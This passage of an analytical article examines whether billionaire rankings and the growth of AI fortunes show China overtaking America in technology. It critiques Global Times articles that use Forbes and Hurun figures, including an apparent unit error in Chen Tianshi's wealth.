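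The best defense of the claim is that the size of a fortune reflects the past. American founders have had decades longer to build companies, and their shares trade in a richer market. Any new Chinese advantage should appear first in how fast fortunes grow and how many new people make them.

Some evidence supports the claim. BestBrokers, a website that compares brokers, used Forbes data to rank billionaires by how fast their wealth grew over a year, and Liang Wenfeng came first in the world. His estimated wealth rose by 3,850 percent, from $1 billion to $39.5 billion, according to 鞭牛士's *梁文锋一年财富暴涨3850%，增速登顶全球亿万富豪榜首* (2026). The number of Chinese AI fortunes also seems to have risen quickly. In March, Hurun's global list included only two new Chinese billionaires with a direct link to AI, according to a report reposted by China Speakers Bureau. The October list has more than 160 people who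 made their money from AI. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the increase, because the October figure includes older fortunes, has a lower wealth threshold and probably uses a looser definition of AI.

Growth doesn't clearly favour China, though. Liang's percentage is so high partly because Forbes started from a very low estimate. Anthropic founders took the next seven places in the same ranking, each with a gain of almost 1,200 percent. On Hurun's global list in March, Page's wealth had grown by 65 percent and Zhang's by 32 percent, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk secures worlds richest title in Hurun Global Rich List 2026*. Share prices also rose more in America. In the year to 1 September, America's Nasdaq index rose by 21 percent, Shenzhen's main index by 8 percent and Shanghai's by 2.7 percent, while Hong Kong's fell by 1 percent.

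The number of newcomers among China's richest people is a stronger argument. Hurun says 65 percent of the people on its list were not there ten years ago. *Turnover at the top* (2026) reports that 17 different people had been China's richest over 27 years, compared with four in the United States, and that Hurun credits the "dynamism" of the Chinese market. China also has 176 more dollar billionaires than the United States, although it has about four times as many people and Hurun's China list includes Hong Kong and Taiwan.

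But high turnover can also mean that fortunes don't last. Yang Huiyan of the property company Country Garden was once China's richest person, and now no mainland developer is in the top 100. China also had few large private fortunes in 1999, so newcomers had fewer rich people to overtake. In 2001, 8.3 billion yuan was enough to lead the list. The newcomers are good evidence that Chinese founders can still start companies in new fields and find investors for them, but those companies clearly don't bring in more revenue from AI than their American rivals.

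### The Global Times returns to the theme

The September article supports its case with one other fortune, Chen Tianshi's, but its figure is almost certainly wrong. Zhang Weilan wrote that Forbes China had put Chen's wealth at about 17.8 billion yuan ($2.65 billion) in January 2026. Three months earlier, Hurun had estimated it at 180 billion yuan, ten times as much, and Fortune's figure was almost as high. In the same sentence as the Forbes China figure, Zhang put the June market value of Cambricon, which Chen founded, at more than 1 trillion yuan, so a fortune of 17.8 billion would mean he owned less than 2 percent of the company.

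She may have confused yuan with dollars. The January list was available in dollars, as The Standard's *ByteDance founder tops Forbes China Rich List as AI newcomer debuts* shows, and $17.8 billion would have been around 125 billion yuan. Chen's wealth would then have fallen by about a quarter since October 2025, which is possible given how volatile Chen's shares are. Or a zero may be missing, since 178 billion yuan would match Hurun's estimate almost exactly. The mistake makes the chip boom look far more sudden than it was, because comparing 17.8 billion yuan with the 205 billion on Hurun's October list suggests that Chen's wealth grew more than elevenfold within the year.

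On 27 October the paper made a similar argument from the Hurun list. In the article, Liu Yang says analysts see the new fortunes as further evidence of China's "rapid rise in technological prowess", but names only one, Bian Yongzu, an editor at the magazine Modernization of Management. Bian argues that when AI, chips and robotics become the main ways to get rich, those fields have achieved a "virtuous cycle" from technical breakthroughs to commercial returns.

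Bian's argument fits Cambricon and ChangXin fairly well, because both make large profits from their products. It doesn't fit DeepSeek, whose founder became one of China's ten richest people before the company had earned much, or Zhipu and MiniMax, which lose money. Liu also leaves out losses. She gives Wang Xingxing's fortune as 69.5 billion yuan without mentioning that it was nearly twice as large in August, and she omits Ma Huateng, whose losses make it harder to treat rich lists as a measure of success in technology.

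She also reports that five of the ten richest people made their money in sectors "such as semiconductors, AI, robotics and new energy". Those sectors are much broader than AI, since new energy includes the battery maker CATL, whose founder is third on the list. Hurun counts AI as the main business of only 10.4 percent of the people on the list.

The October article includes a kind of evidence that the September one lacked. Liu cites official figures showing that China's chip exports grew by 99.1 percent in the first three quarters of 2026 and its output of industrial robots by nearly 30 percent. Exports are sales to foreign customers, so they are better evidence of commercial success than an investor's estimate of a company's value. But memory prices rose sharply during the year, so some of the growth in chip exports must have come from higher prices for the same chips.
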